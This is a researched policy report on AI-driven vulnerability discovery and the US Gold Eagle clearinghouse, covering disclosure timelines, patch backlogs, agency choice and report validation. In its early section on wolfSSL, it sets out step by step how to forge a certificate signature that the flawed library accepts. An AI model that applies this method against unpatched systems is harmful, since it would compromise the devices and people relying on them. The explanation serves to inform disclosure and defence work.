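# Government-run AI cybersecurity clearinghouses: purpose, design and information-sharing between developers and the state

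## How software flaws are reported, and how AI changed the volume

An AI cybersecurity clearinghouse is a central office that receives reports of software flaws and security incidents connected with AI, checks them, and passes them to the people who can act on them. The United States announced the first large one, Gold Eagle, on 14 July 2026, a month after the federal government ordered its creation. By then AI models were finding flaws in widely used software faster than people could confirm and repair them. Clearinghouses add to a much older system. Since the 1980s, researchers, software makers and a few public bodies have privately warned each other about flaws, and they have developed customs, deadlines and a numbering scheme for doing so.

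### One flaw, from discovery to repair

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that someone could use to make the software do something it should not. In March 2026, the AI company Anthropic found a serious vulnerability in wolfSSL, an open-source encryption library used by billions of devices, while testing Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released.

wolfSSL checks certificates, the files that websites use to prove their identity. A certificate carries the signature of an authority that the device already trusts. To check the signature, wolfSSL reduces the certificate's contents to a short number, called a hash, and tests the signature against that hash and the authority's public key. According to Anthropic's published record of the flaw, *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, wolfSSL used the hashing method named in the certificate, took the testing method from the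 authority's key, and never checked that the two matched. An attacker could name a method for which wolfSSL skips the hashing, and wolfSSL would then test the signature against a hash of zero.

A zero hash is enough to break the signature check. The signature is a pair of numbers, r and s. With a zero hash, the check only tests whether the x-coordinate of the point (r/s)·Q equals r, where Q is the authority's public key. Anyone can pass this test by choosing a number k, setting r to the x-coordinate of k·Q, and setting s to r/k. Then r/s equals k and the equation holds, without the authority's secret key. A working method of using a flaw to attack a system, like this one, is called an exploit. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview built one for wolfSSL.

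Anthropic told wolfSSL's maintainers about the flaw on 26 March, the day it logged the finding, and they acknowledged the report that same day. (A maintainer is a person or group responsible for an open-source program, often unpaid.) Coordinated disclosure means telling the makers of software about a flaw privately, so that a patch, the change that removes the flaw, exists before the public hears of it. The agreed period of secrecy is called an embargo. Anthropic's policy in 2026 allowed 90 days for a patch, and wolfSSL released its patch on 8 April, after 13 days. If nobody had answered, Anthropic would have aimed to contact a coordinator after 30 days. A coordinator is a third party that carries reports between finders and software makers and arranges the timing. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) describes that rule and announces that Anthropic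 would shorten both periods. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked as a coordinator since 1988.

The flaw also needed a public identifier. The CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each known flaw one number, so that a bank, a software vendor and a government office can be sure they mean the same flaw. Many software makers are allowed to issue numbers for their own products, and wolfSSL (2026) reserved CVE-2026-5194 on 30 March and published the entry on 9 April, the day after the patch. The entry lists the affected versions and a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. On 21 April the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added its assessment that there were no known attacks, that an attack would be hard to automate, and that a successful attacker would gain total control. Anthropic held back its full technical account until 2 June, 55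 days after the patch, to give users time to update.

Neither Anthropic's timeline nor the CVE entry gives a date on which the devices that contain wolfSSL took up the new version. The dates are clearer for a flaw in curl, a tool for moving data over networks. The project received the report on 20 May and released a corrected version on 24 June, according to curl's *HTTP/2 stream-dependency tree UAF* (2026). But most people get curl as part of another product, such as Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. Ubuntu published its notice of corrected packages on 9 July, as OSV's *USN-8525-1* (2026) records, and ordinary Ubuntu users could install the fix only after that.

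### What Project Glasswing found, and how much of it got fixed

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing with Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and others (Anthropic, 2026). It gave partners access to its Mythos Preview model to search their own software for flaws, and searched open-source projects itself. By 22 May about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a good part of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic did not say how many of the ten thousand flaws the partners had fixed.

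The open-source half is easier to follow because Anthropic publishes running totals. Coopersmith (2026) shared the first set with an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Garrity (2026) reviewed the August update for the data firm VulnCheck in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The November figures come from Anthropic's own dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

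| Date of count (2026) | Candidate flaws | Reported to maintainers | Patched | Patched, as share of reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 6.1% |
| 26 August | 26,153 | – | 421 | – |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 12.4% |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled between May and November, but the number without a patch rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over those five months, the total number of reports rose by about 21 a day and the total number of patches by about three. The May and November figures are not strictly comparable, because the November count includes other Claude models and excludes duplicates that Anthropic had since found among its own reports.

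VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower rate, well under one per cent, by dividing 217 fixes by all 37,966 findings. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared this with the dashboard and found that both fix counts are Anthropic's own. Its public ledger marks 217 findings as "fixed", while maintainers have released fixes for 629. Dividing by 37,966 also counts some 33,000 candidates against the project, though maintainers have seen almost none of them. The 12.4 per cent figure is fairer but still approximate, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without any outside check, and some of those will describe nothing that needs a patch.

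In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) found it odd that almost none of the flaws had patches and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. The ledger partly addresses this objection. Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding in advance, and anyone can check the released details against it once the embargo ends. The public still cannot see what partners find and quietly fix in their own products.

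Anthropic gave three reasons for the low count in May: the 90 days had barely begun, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and the people doing the work were already overloaded. The first reason is now much weaker, because in November Anthropic was still holding high- and critical-severity reports that had passed the 90-day deadline, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

### From finding to checking and fixing

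The rise in reports affects projects differently. The curl project is a useful example because its software runs on more than 30 billion devices and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes publicly about the reports it receives. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Stenberg (2025) counted three or four security reports a week, which a team of seven assessed by hand. Only a small fraction were real vulnerabilities. The project stopped handling such reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026, except from customers with paid support, so that its maintainers could rest, as the Russian news site OpenNET reported in *Проект Curl на месяц прекратит приём отчётов об уязвимостях*. By October, in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) was describing an "avalanche" that had left all the key maintainers overloaded. Since 26 October, curl has kept only high and critical flaws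 secret while it works on them. It immediately posts reports of less severe flaws on a public page, where more people can help but attackers can also read them. Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw, but he sees no way to avoid it and limits the practice to flaws below high severity because they do limited harm. Over 90 per cent of submissions in recent years fell below high severity.

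The quality of AI reports is part of the problem. VulnCheck reports that of 34 published reports from Anthropic, curl's maintainers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low in severity, with nine still waiting. Claude also often rates severity too high. Among flaws for which the ledger had both ratings, Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while maintainers had rated 51.3 per cent that way. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which looks after another encryption library, had a better experience. He said that AI reports were appalling 18 months earlier, but that Anthropic's were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He told Help Net Security in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) that a report with a working exploit is nearly finished work for an engineer, who can verify it at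 once. Curl also has plenty of real flaws. One recent release fixed 18, the oldest from March 2001, according to SC Media's *Curl fixes 18 vulnerabilities, including a 25-year-old bug*.

Discovery is no longer the bottleneck. Anthropic wrote in May that progress now depends on how fast people can verify, disclose and patch flaws, and its November figures support this at each stage. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 of those had been reported to maintainers. The remainder includes duplicates, but also confirmed flaws that nobody has had time to report. In October Anthropic began offering to send projects unchecked findings directly, which speeds up delivery but leaves the checking to the maintainers.

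Patching seems to depend more on who has to fix a flaw than on how hard the fix is to write. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, customers used a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws. By then, 97 open-source flaws had been patched. Anthropic says the businesses were repairing their own code, while open-source fixes have to go through volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

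### The strain on the public lists

Every confirmed flaw is then added to the public lists. The non-profit MITRE runs the CVE list, largely with money from the US Department of Homeland Security, and the programme almost collapsed in 2025 when its contract was about to expire. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, copies each CVE entry into the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and "enriches" it with a severity score and the exact product versions affected. Security teams feed this data into automated tools that rank which flaws to patch first.

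The CVE list grew by 48,171 entries in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). The inspector general of the Commerce Department, NIST's parent agency, projected more than 60,000 for 2026. VulnCheck had counted 93,450 by 9 November. Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026) put the total above 100,000 nine days later, probably using a somewhat different method from VulnCheck's.

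AI is not the only cause of all this, and neither is Anthropic. VulnCheck could trace only 442 of the year's CVEs to Anthropic, about half of one per cent, though that excludes flaws other people found with other models, and most of the flaws Anthropic has reported do not have a CVE number yet. The NVD's backlog began well before, in February 2024, when NIST let the contract for its analysts lapse after two years' notice, and by the end of 2025 more than 27,000 entries were waiting. Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) reports that the inspector general also found that NIST was calculating severity scores for entries that mostly had one already, and that NIST and CISA were paying the same contractor to do much the same analysis twice.

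In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every entry in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). It had enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, and was still falling behind. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to use and to flaws in software that is used by the federal government or belongs to certain critical categories, such as operating systems and browsers. It still lists the rest but marks them "Not Scheduled" (Help Net Security, *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs*, 2026). A maintainer cannot set flaws aside so easily. Stenberg considered ignoring low-severity ones, but if curl refuses to give a real flaw a CVE number, someone else will issue one through the CVE programme's appeals process.

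### What a clearinghouse does, and four kinds of information

A clearinghouse collects reports from many sources, checks them, merges those that describe the same flaw, and passes the result to whoever can act. A coordinator usually works on one case at a time, and the CVE list mainly names flaws that are public or about to be. Neither brings together all the private reports, and AI makes that gap more important. Anthropic found 1,654 duplicates in its own ledger alone. It also says that separate finders are increasingly finding the same flaw, so it will cut its embargo for serious flaws from 90 days to 30 in January 2027. Two developers searching the same library cannot know that they are about to send its maintainers the same report unless a third party hears from both.

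Companies were the first to respond. Red Hat and IBM announced a $5 billion effort in May 2026 to find flaws and supply tested patches, and the security company Chainguard offered to act as a maintainer of last resort. In *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026), Gunnar Hellekson of Red Hat told TechTarget that there is often "no one you can call" about a flaw in open-source software.

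Proposals for a government clearinghouse tend to run together four kinds of information, which need different recipients:

- **Flaws that AI finds in other people's software.** The wolfSSL case is one. The maintainer can fix the flaw, and everyone who uses the software then has to install the patch.
- **Flaws in AI systems themselves.** Here the AI developer is the one who needs the report. Anthropic keeps the two apart, with one policy for what Claude finds elsewhere and another for what outside researchers find in Anthropic's systems.
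- **AI incidents and misuse.** An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused, aided or nearly caused a security breach or similar harm. There may be no flaw to patch at all, and the people who need to know are victims, other developers and sometimes the police.
- **What a new model is able to do.** The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos Preview was the first to complete both of its simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. Nobody can patch that. Its use is as a warning of what attackers may soon be able to do.

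The US government built Gold Eagle to address flaws that AI finds in other people's software. Anthropic, which supports it, describes it in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* as a coordinated effort to fix vulnerabilities. For this work, engineers must be able to reproduce a bug and know which maintainer to contact. Finding out what an unreleased model can do requires either access to the model or a developer willing to share that information.

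## Choosing the purpose and the agency in charge

Gold Eagle's purpose and host agency come from one sentence in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Under section 2(d), the Treasury Secretary had 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. The Secretary had to consult the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity, along with CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence service.

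### What section 2(d) covers

The clearinghouse's first listed task is to coordinate and "deconflict" scanning, which means running an AI model over a program's code to look for flaws. Deconflicting means arranging who searches which software so that people do not repeat each other's work. Suppose two banks and an AI developer all plan to search the same encryption library next month. If each tells the clearinghouse, its staff can leave the library to one and point the other two to programs that nobody has searched. This happens before anyone has found a flaw, so the clearinghouse needs to know what firms plan to search. Firms do not normally share that information, which also suggests what software they depend on.

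The clearinghouse must also discover flaws and validate them, which means confirming that they are real, usually by reproducing them. It must therefore search for flaws itself as well as receive other people's reports. At the launch, a senior White House official said that the search would use closed models from the leading developers, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. People already find flaws faster than maintainers can patch them, so the clearinghouse will add to the backlog of unpatched flaws unless it also helps with repairs.

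The last task is to coordinate and prioritise "remediation and distribution of vulnerability patches". Remediation means fixing a flaw, or limiting the harm where no fix is possible. This is the most ambitious task, because the clearinghouse owns none of the software. In the wolfSSL case, the library's maintainers wrote the patch, and device makers then had to pass it on. A clearinghouse controls neither step, but its staff can tell maintainers which flaw is urgent, lend them engineers, and tell operators of affected systems that a patch exists.

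The government must do all of this "in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure" (services such as power, water, hospitals and banks). No firm has to report a flaw, search where the clearinghouse suggests, or install anything. The sentence does not mention software companies or open-source maintainers, although they would write nearly all the patches. The order also provides no new money, and everything in it is "subject to the availability of appropriations".

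The remit is fairly narrow and covers only flaws in software. (Another part of the order deals with government access to models before release.) Some early accounts were broader. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes a place to centralise information on AI-related vulnerabilities and threats. Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, told CyberScoop that it was too early to know how much AI threats would differ from existing ones. He said it might turn out that "phishing is still phishing", meaning that a fraudulent email is the same problem whether a person or an AI writes it. A clearinghouse with a narrow remit does not have to settle that question, because there is already good evidence that AI has raised the number of flaws.

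### What the government has disclosed

The announcement came on 14 July, 12 days after the order's deadline. The White House (2026) stated that Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and rank flaws from several industries, using the government's "existing authorities and resources". Treasury leads it, with CISA and the Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War). On a press call that day, officials described a joint team of government and industry engineers who would sort, rank and fix flaws. They were still building a way to send details to the people affected without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. They added that the effort depended on the 2015 Sharing Act, which protects firms that share threat information and was due to expire in September. CNN's Hadas Gold (2026) reported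 in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that the White House would not say which companies were taking part.

Some press coverage described a new platform called "VINTS", almost certainly a mishearing of VINCE, the web platform on which CERT/CC has run disclosure cases since 2020 and which CISA also uses. The law firm K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains more clearly that there are two systems. The new one, Gold Eagle's own platform, collects AI-generated reports and passes selected ones to VINCE, where people contact the software's makers in the usual way. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC's parent, runs VINCE and helped the government build the new platform.

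In a fact sheet published on 14 August, CISA called Gold Eagle "a software capability" for taking in AI-enabled reports, validating them and removing duplicates, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. Reports that meet CISA's standards for coordinated disclosure open a case in VINCE, and CISA said it meant Gold Eagle to supplement private efforts, not replace them, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. The White House had described Gold Eagle more ambitiously in July, when it talked about engineers fixing flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before".

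CISA also divided the reports into two streams, based on how someone found the flaw. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, quotes CISA's guidance: "for traditional vulnerability disclosure, continue to use VINCE." The method of discovery has no bearing on how dangerous a flaw is or who has to fix it. The division is also hard to apply, because a researcher may use AI for only part of a search. A wrong choice would probably do little damage, since serious reports should end up in VINCE by either route.

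The most recent official account of Gold Eagle's progress dates from 28 October. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, Jay Gazlay, then acting head of vulnerability management at CISA, said the platform was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases, with AI doing the first sorting. That is more than the whole CVE list takes in over a year. The word "preparing" suggests that most of those cases had yet to arrive three months after the launch.

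By early December the government had not published a list of members, a budget, the number of reports received or the number of resulting patches. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. At the end of July, K&L Gates could find no guidance on how a company joins, how the government protects what a company submits, or how officials decide what is urgent. CISA's August guidance partly explains how a company joins. Without figures on results, outsiders can judge Gold Eagle only by its design.

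### How much each function is worth

Deconfliction attracts the most doubt. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, told Cybersecurity Dive that it "only works on the people inside the tent". Independent researchers around the world will keep searching whatever they like and writing directly to maintainers. She sees two smaller gains. Government agencies could stop duplicating each other's scans. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she adds that members might use less computing power on the same targets.

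The figures so far suggest that a clearinghouse would cover few of the flaws being found. VulnCheck could trace only a tiny share of the year's CVE entries to Anthropic. That share will grow, and a clearinghouse that included all the large AI developers would cover more. But most flaws would still be found by people who had never told Gold Eagle what they were examining. The saving to members might be worthwhile anyway, because scanning is expensive. The clearinghouse would do little for maintainers, who receive duplicate reports from both members and outsiders.

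Whether to include validation is harder to decide. Dan Lorenc, the chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that worry about it was "probably a bit outdated", because organisations using Mythos and similar models have become much better at separating real flaws from invented ones. Anthropic's figures partly support this, since outside firms confirmed nearly all the candidate flaws they reviewed. Yet curl's maintainers rejected most of the published Anthropic reports they had assessed. One likely reason for the difference is that a bug can be real and easy to reproduce but useless to an attacker. A maintainer deciding whether it is a security problem would then reject a report that a reviewer had confirmed by checking only that the bug exists.

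If that is right, validation is still useful, but deciding whether a flaw matters is now harder than confirming that it exists. Gazlay, giving the official view in October, said that most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored" and that he needs proof of what an attacker could do before he tells anybody to act. AI can help to supply that proof as well as find the flaws. MeriTalk reports that Gazlay's own team used a leading model to turn a fairly minor flaw, which could only knock a system out of service, into one that lets an attacker run programs on it remotely. Moussouris wrote in July that validation was still largely human work, even at Anthropic. A clearinghouse that promises to validate hundreds of thousands of cases would therefore need either a great many analysts or a degree of trust in automated judgement that nobody has yet shown to be safe at that scale.

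The experts were most supportive of the last task, especially warning people who run vulnerable systems and telling them what to do. Lorenc called this "a really important role for the government". Log4j, an open-source logging tool, shows why. Other software makers had built it into a very large number of products without documenting it. After a critical flaw came to light in 2021, CISA, companies and others spent months working out which products contained Log4j, according to CyberScoop. Many operators could not protect their systems because they did not know they had it.

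A good warning also has to cover cases where users cannot rely on an official patch. The owners of some one-of-a-kind industrial systems cannot simply install an update, so they need advice on other ways to limit the risk. Sometimes a user of an old, unsupported program has written a patch that other users have never heard of. Cybersecurity Dive suggests that a clearinghouse could publicize such patches, which would cost little and would not need anyone's permission.

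Moussouris objects that a central office cannot rank patches for everyone. A hospital, a bank and a federal agency run different systems and have different things to lose, so the right order for one will be wrong for another. She points out in Luta Security's post that at least two of the four criteria in CISA's own patching rules for federal agencies depend on the organisation applying them. This counts against a single national list of what to patch first, but not against sending operators the facts they need to make their own lists: that attackers are using a flaw, which products contain it, and what to do until a patch arrives.

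### Which agency should run it

There were practical reasons to choose Treasury. It already deals with large banks, which were among the first companies to use Mythos, and K&L Gates expects Gold Eagle to approach banks and other financial firms first. The experts Cybersecurity Dive interviewed still thought Treasury was a poor choice. Moussouris argued that disclosure depends on trust, and that researchers, maintainers and software companies have had decades to build that trust with CERT/CC and also have working relationships with CISA. She said Treasury "has neither the coordination mission nor those relationships".

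Treasury has another difficulty with the firms it knows best, the banks. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank that reports flaws to Gold Eagle could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. Treasury houses the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The Comptroller's staff may never see a Gold Eagle report, but the government has published nothing that would let a bank's lawyers rule out that possibility. The question would not arise at an agency that houses no regulators.

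The obvious alternative is CISA. Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of Corridor, a firm that secures AI-written code, says Congress gave CISA the job of warning people about vulnerabilities and the government should "go back to the system that we had set up". CISA already runs a disclosure programme on VINCE. Its weakness is a shortage of staff, about a third of whom it lost in the first year of the Trump administration (Smalley 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). Cybersecurity Dive reports that the administration also ended an important mechanism for working with industry and froze many of CISA's partnerships with infrastructure operators.

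The administration has since moved both to rebuild CISA's staff and to cut it. In June the Homeland Security Secretary promised to refill about 600 CISA jobs, and by September about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances. But the White House's budget proposal for 2027 would cut $385 million and about 867 positions from CISA, according to MeriTalk's *Trump's CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. CISA has also had no confirmed director in the president's first two years. At a hearing in November, the nominee, Michael LoSapio, would not commit to hiring more staff, as CyberScoop's *Dems call CISA nominee 'disqualified' after nomination hearing* reports. Some members of Congress still see CISA as the right agency for this kind of work. House Republicans introduced four bills on AI and cybersecurity that month. Two of them would give CISA a board to investigate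 major cyber incidents and a pilot scheme to bring in AI specialists, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

An intelligence agency would bring deeper knowledge of foreign hackers than Treasury or CISA has. The NSA watches these hackers and has a good idea of what they are after. It also has technical staff who can judge an AI model's skill at hacking, and the order gives its director the job of deciding which models are powerful enough to need special handling. But intelligence agencies use unpatched flaws to spy, so a firm that reports one to the NSA has reason to wonder what the agency will do with it. The government has an equities process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence use. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* states that reports the agency collects under its own disclosure policy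 do not go through that process. An intelligence agency would find it much harder to make the same promise credibly.

The remaining option is to give the reports to a body outside the government, as Gold Eagle does in part. The Software Engineering Institute is a federally funded research and development centre, which means that the government funds it and sets its mission, but a university or non-profit runs it. K&L Gates explains why firms might trust such a centre with their secrets. The centre generally may not compete with private companies, must avoid conflicts of interest, and must work independently and in the public interest. An ordinary contractor, by contrast, could use information about unpatched flaws in a rival's product to compete for business. In return for accepting these restrictions, the centre gets access to more government and company data than an ordinary contractor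 would.

The arrangement is complicated because the Institute answers to several departments. The Department of Defense sponsors it and in 2025 renewed Carnegie Mellon's contract to run it for another five years (Carnegie Mellon University, *Renewed Mission*). The CERT Coordination Center, which is part of the Institute, names CISA as its sponsor. Treasury, which leads Gold Eagle, sponsors neither. A research centre may work for a non-sponsoring agency only under limited legal powers, and only where private firms cannot do the work. K&L Gates therefore advises contractors to watch which legal route Treasury uses.

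Secrecy is the other complication, because these centres owe their sponsor full disclosure of their affairs. A bank that sends a report to a Treasury programme might know that a university handles it, but not that the university's centre owes this disclosure to the Department of Defense. K&L Gates says the duty may not fit easily with the confidentiality firms expect, and that they should find out who can see what, though it does not claim that the department can read individual reports. The government could settle much of this by publishing the terms on which the Institute holds reports.

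Of the four, the best arrangement is probably for the Institute to hold the reports and CISA to direct the work, with Treasury bringing in the banks and the NSA supplying what it knows about attackers. Gold Eagle is already close to this, since CISA helps to run it and its cases pass through VINCE. The new arrangement would change who sets the priorities and who answers for failures. CISA's staff shortage is a serious objection, but money and hiring can fix it, whereas Treasury would need years to earn the trust of thousands of maintainers. Neither agency could make the programme work without more analysts at CERT/CC, which Moussouris says lacks the funding for a programme of this size.

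### Whether the government needs to run one at all

Stamos thinks Gold Eagle is unnecessary because "the private sector is doing a great job here". In Luta Security's post, Moussouris describes three industry hubs that started work at about the same time. The Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, created Akrites to coordinate disclosure. Chainguard created Athena, which organises findings from different sources. IBM and Red Hat launched Lightwell, which sells the fixes. Moussouris notes that Gold Eagle partly overlaps with each of them, and suggests that adding another organisation may not help if the aim was to stop people duplicating work.

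The number of organisations is still rising. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* also lists an industry group called the Open Secure AI Alliance and a California programme, announced on 10 August, to find flaws and strengthen networks across state systems and critical infrastructure. Somebody who finds a serious flaw in a widely used library now has to consider whether to tell the maintainer, several hubs, CISA and perhaps a state office. Lorenc expects to end up with "some flowchart about who you tell in what order", and says that the people running the hubs hope to work smoothly with Gold Eagle and with each other. He doubts that anyone will report to the government first, but expects people to go there when a flaw needs national coordination.

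The hubs may also make Gold Eagle's structure harder to defend. A research centre can work for an outside agency only if private firms cannot do the work, and each service that Akrites, Athena or Lightwell offers makes it slightly harder to show that they cannot.

Noah Ringler, who used to lead AI policy at the Department of Homeland Security, makes a narrower argument than Stamos. He told Cybersecurity Dive that he could not see why the government needed a separate clearinghouse when it could give more resources to the existing structures for sharing vulnerabilities. Stamos still sees a role for the government, since he wants it to restaff CISA and rebuild its relationships. Both men object to a new institution but leave room for public money and public warnings. Some of Gold Eagle's design already meets their objection, because it feeds an existing platform and programme. The new elements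 are Treasury's leadership and the software for sorting AI reports. The software would be just as useful to CISA on its own.

Those who see a place for the government point mainly to two things that the hubs lack, the first of which is knowledge of attackers. Cybersecurity Dive points out that the government understands what foreign states want to spy on or sabotage and which industries criminal gangs are turning to. This knowledge can change which flaw a maintainer fixes first, and no company has all of it. Its value depends on how much officials will share, since much of it is classified. There is also a limit to how much it can help a clearinghouse concerned with newly found flaws. Gazlay said in October that attackers are "still just walking in" to critical infrastructure with the tools they already know how to use.

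The stronger argument concerns small operators. Lightwell sells to customers, and while a large bank can afford to buy fixes or hire people to find its flaws, a rural hospital or a town's water company usually cannot. The order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get help with cybersecurity tools, although it does so in the section on CISA's duties, not the one on the clearinghouse. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer at CISA, told GovCIO Media & Research for *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that sharing what AI has found would most help local governments and other small operators that lack the means to find out for themselves.

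Senator Elissa Slotkin told the November hearing that CISA had identified a threat to water systems in July and sent people to brief those affected. She was objecting to the proposed budget, which would cut the programmes that give utilities and states such warnings, MeriTalk reports. If Congress accepts those cuts, Gold Eagle could become better at sorting flaws while the government loses the staff who tell small water companies what to do about them.

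## Receiving, checking and merging reports

Before anyone can warn a water company about a flaw, someone has to work out from a report what the flaw is, whether it is real, and which products contain it. This is intake, the first of five steps in CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*. CISA gathers, confirms and catalogues reports before working with the software's makers on a patch. Gold Eagle's main job is to automate most of intake, because there are now too many reports for people to read.

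### What a usable report contains

An analyst who receives a report has to be able to repeat what the finder did. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* is a good guide to the minimum a report should contain. CERT/CC asks for the product's full name and the version tested, a technical description with a working proof of concept if possible, the conditions an attack needs, what an attacker would gain, and the tools the finder used. Finders may use a pseudonym, and CERT/CC gives their contact details to the software's makers unless the finders object.

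Each item saves the analyst some work. A good report of the wolfSSL flaw, for instance, would name the affected versions, attach a forged certificate, and explain that wolfSSL accepts the certificate when it should reject it. An analyst could confirm that in minutes without following the mathematics. Without the certificate, the analyst would have to build one from the description, which requires knowledge of cryptography.

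Reports of flaws found by AI are more useful if they also include a suggested patch and a list of who else knows about the flaw. A patch that stops the proof of concept from working shows roughly where the mistake is and gives the maintainer a starting point for a fix. The list should include whether the finder has already told the maintainer or another coordinator, and when the finder plans to publish. Otherwise the clearinghouse may send the maintainer a report they already received weeks earlier.

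CERT/CC designed its form for someone reporting one flaw, or a few in the same product. The finder types into text boxes and can attach a single file of up to 10 MB. An AI developer with a thousand findings needs to send them as data that a program can read. One common format is SARIF, in which scanning tools list the file, line and type of each suspected mistake. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's code-scanning tool, Codex Security, exports its results in SARIF. Later in the process, software makers publish their advisories in a format called CSAF, and the CVE list has its own record format.

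These formats don't cover the step between suspecting a flaw and confirming it. A SARIF file can show where a flaw might be, but not that an attacker could use it, and an advisory normally comes after somebody has confirmed the flaw. The proof, which is what the analyst needs most, has to be sent alongside the data. It might be a program, a specially made file or instructions for setting up a test machine.

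Changing a government form can also be slow, because federal agencies need White House approval for forms that collect information from the public. CISA published its first notice about its disclosure platform on 30 October 2024 and received approval on 12 February 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves CISA CVD Program ICR* (2026). Small changes are usually approved faster, but a substantial new set of questions about AI findings might have to go through the full process again.

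### Checking that a flaw is real

An analyst or an AI agent checks a report by installing the affected version of the software in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from real ones. The isolation is needed because the proof is an attack and may do more than the sender admits. The checker turns on the usual protections, runs the proof, and sees whether it produces the result the report claims. If there is a patch, the checker installs it and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, the patch is incomplete or the finder has misunderstood the flaw.

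OpenAI showed in mid-October 2026 how much of this AI can do. It used an unreleased model to search the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs Android phones and much of the cloud. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the sequence:

1. AI agents picked out the parts of the kernel that matter for security and that an ordinary user can reach, about 7 per cent of more than 40 million lines.
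2. A second group of agents searched those parts and found 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours.
3. Other agents tried to trigger each one in a virtual machine. In 30 hours they reproduced 1,724, or 74.7 per cent.
4. The next agents attacked machines with standard protections switched on. They produced 1,169 working exploits that gave an ordinary user full control, as well as 291 proofs that leaked information.
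5. OpenAI grouped the exploits that used the same flaw, which left 948 distinct flaws, and had its model write a patch for each.

The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per flaw. Security researchers at OpenAI review every exploit, patch and severity rating before anything goes to the kernel's maintainers.

A clearinghouse could run most of these steps on reports from outsiders. A quarter of the candidates failed at the third step, but only 3 per cent of those failures came from a mistake in the model's analysis, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*. A failure to reproduce a flaw is therefore weak evidence that the flaw does not exist, and a clearinghouse should send such a report back with questions instead of rejecting it.

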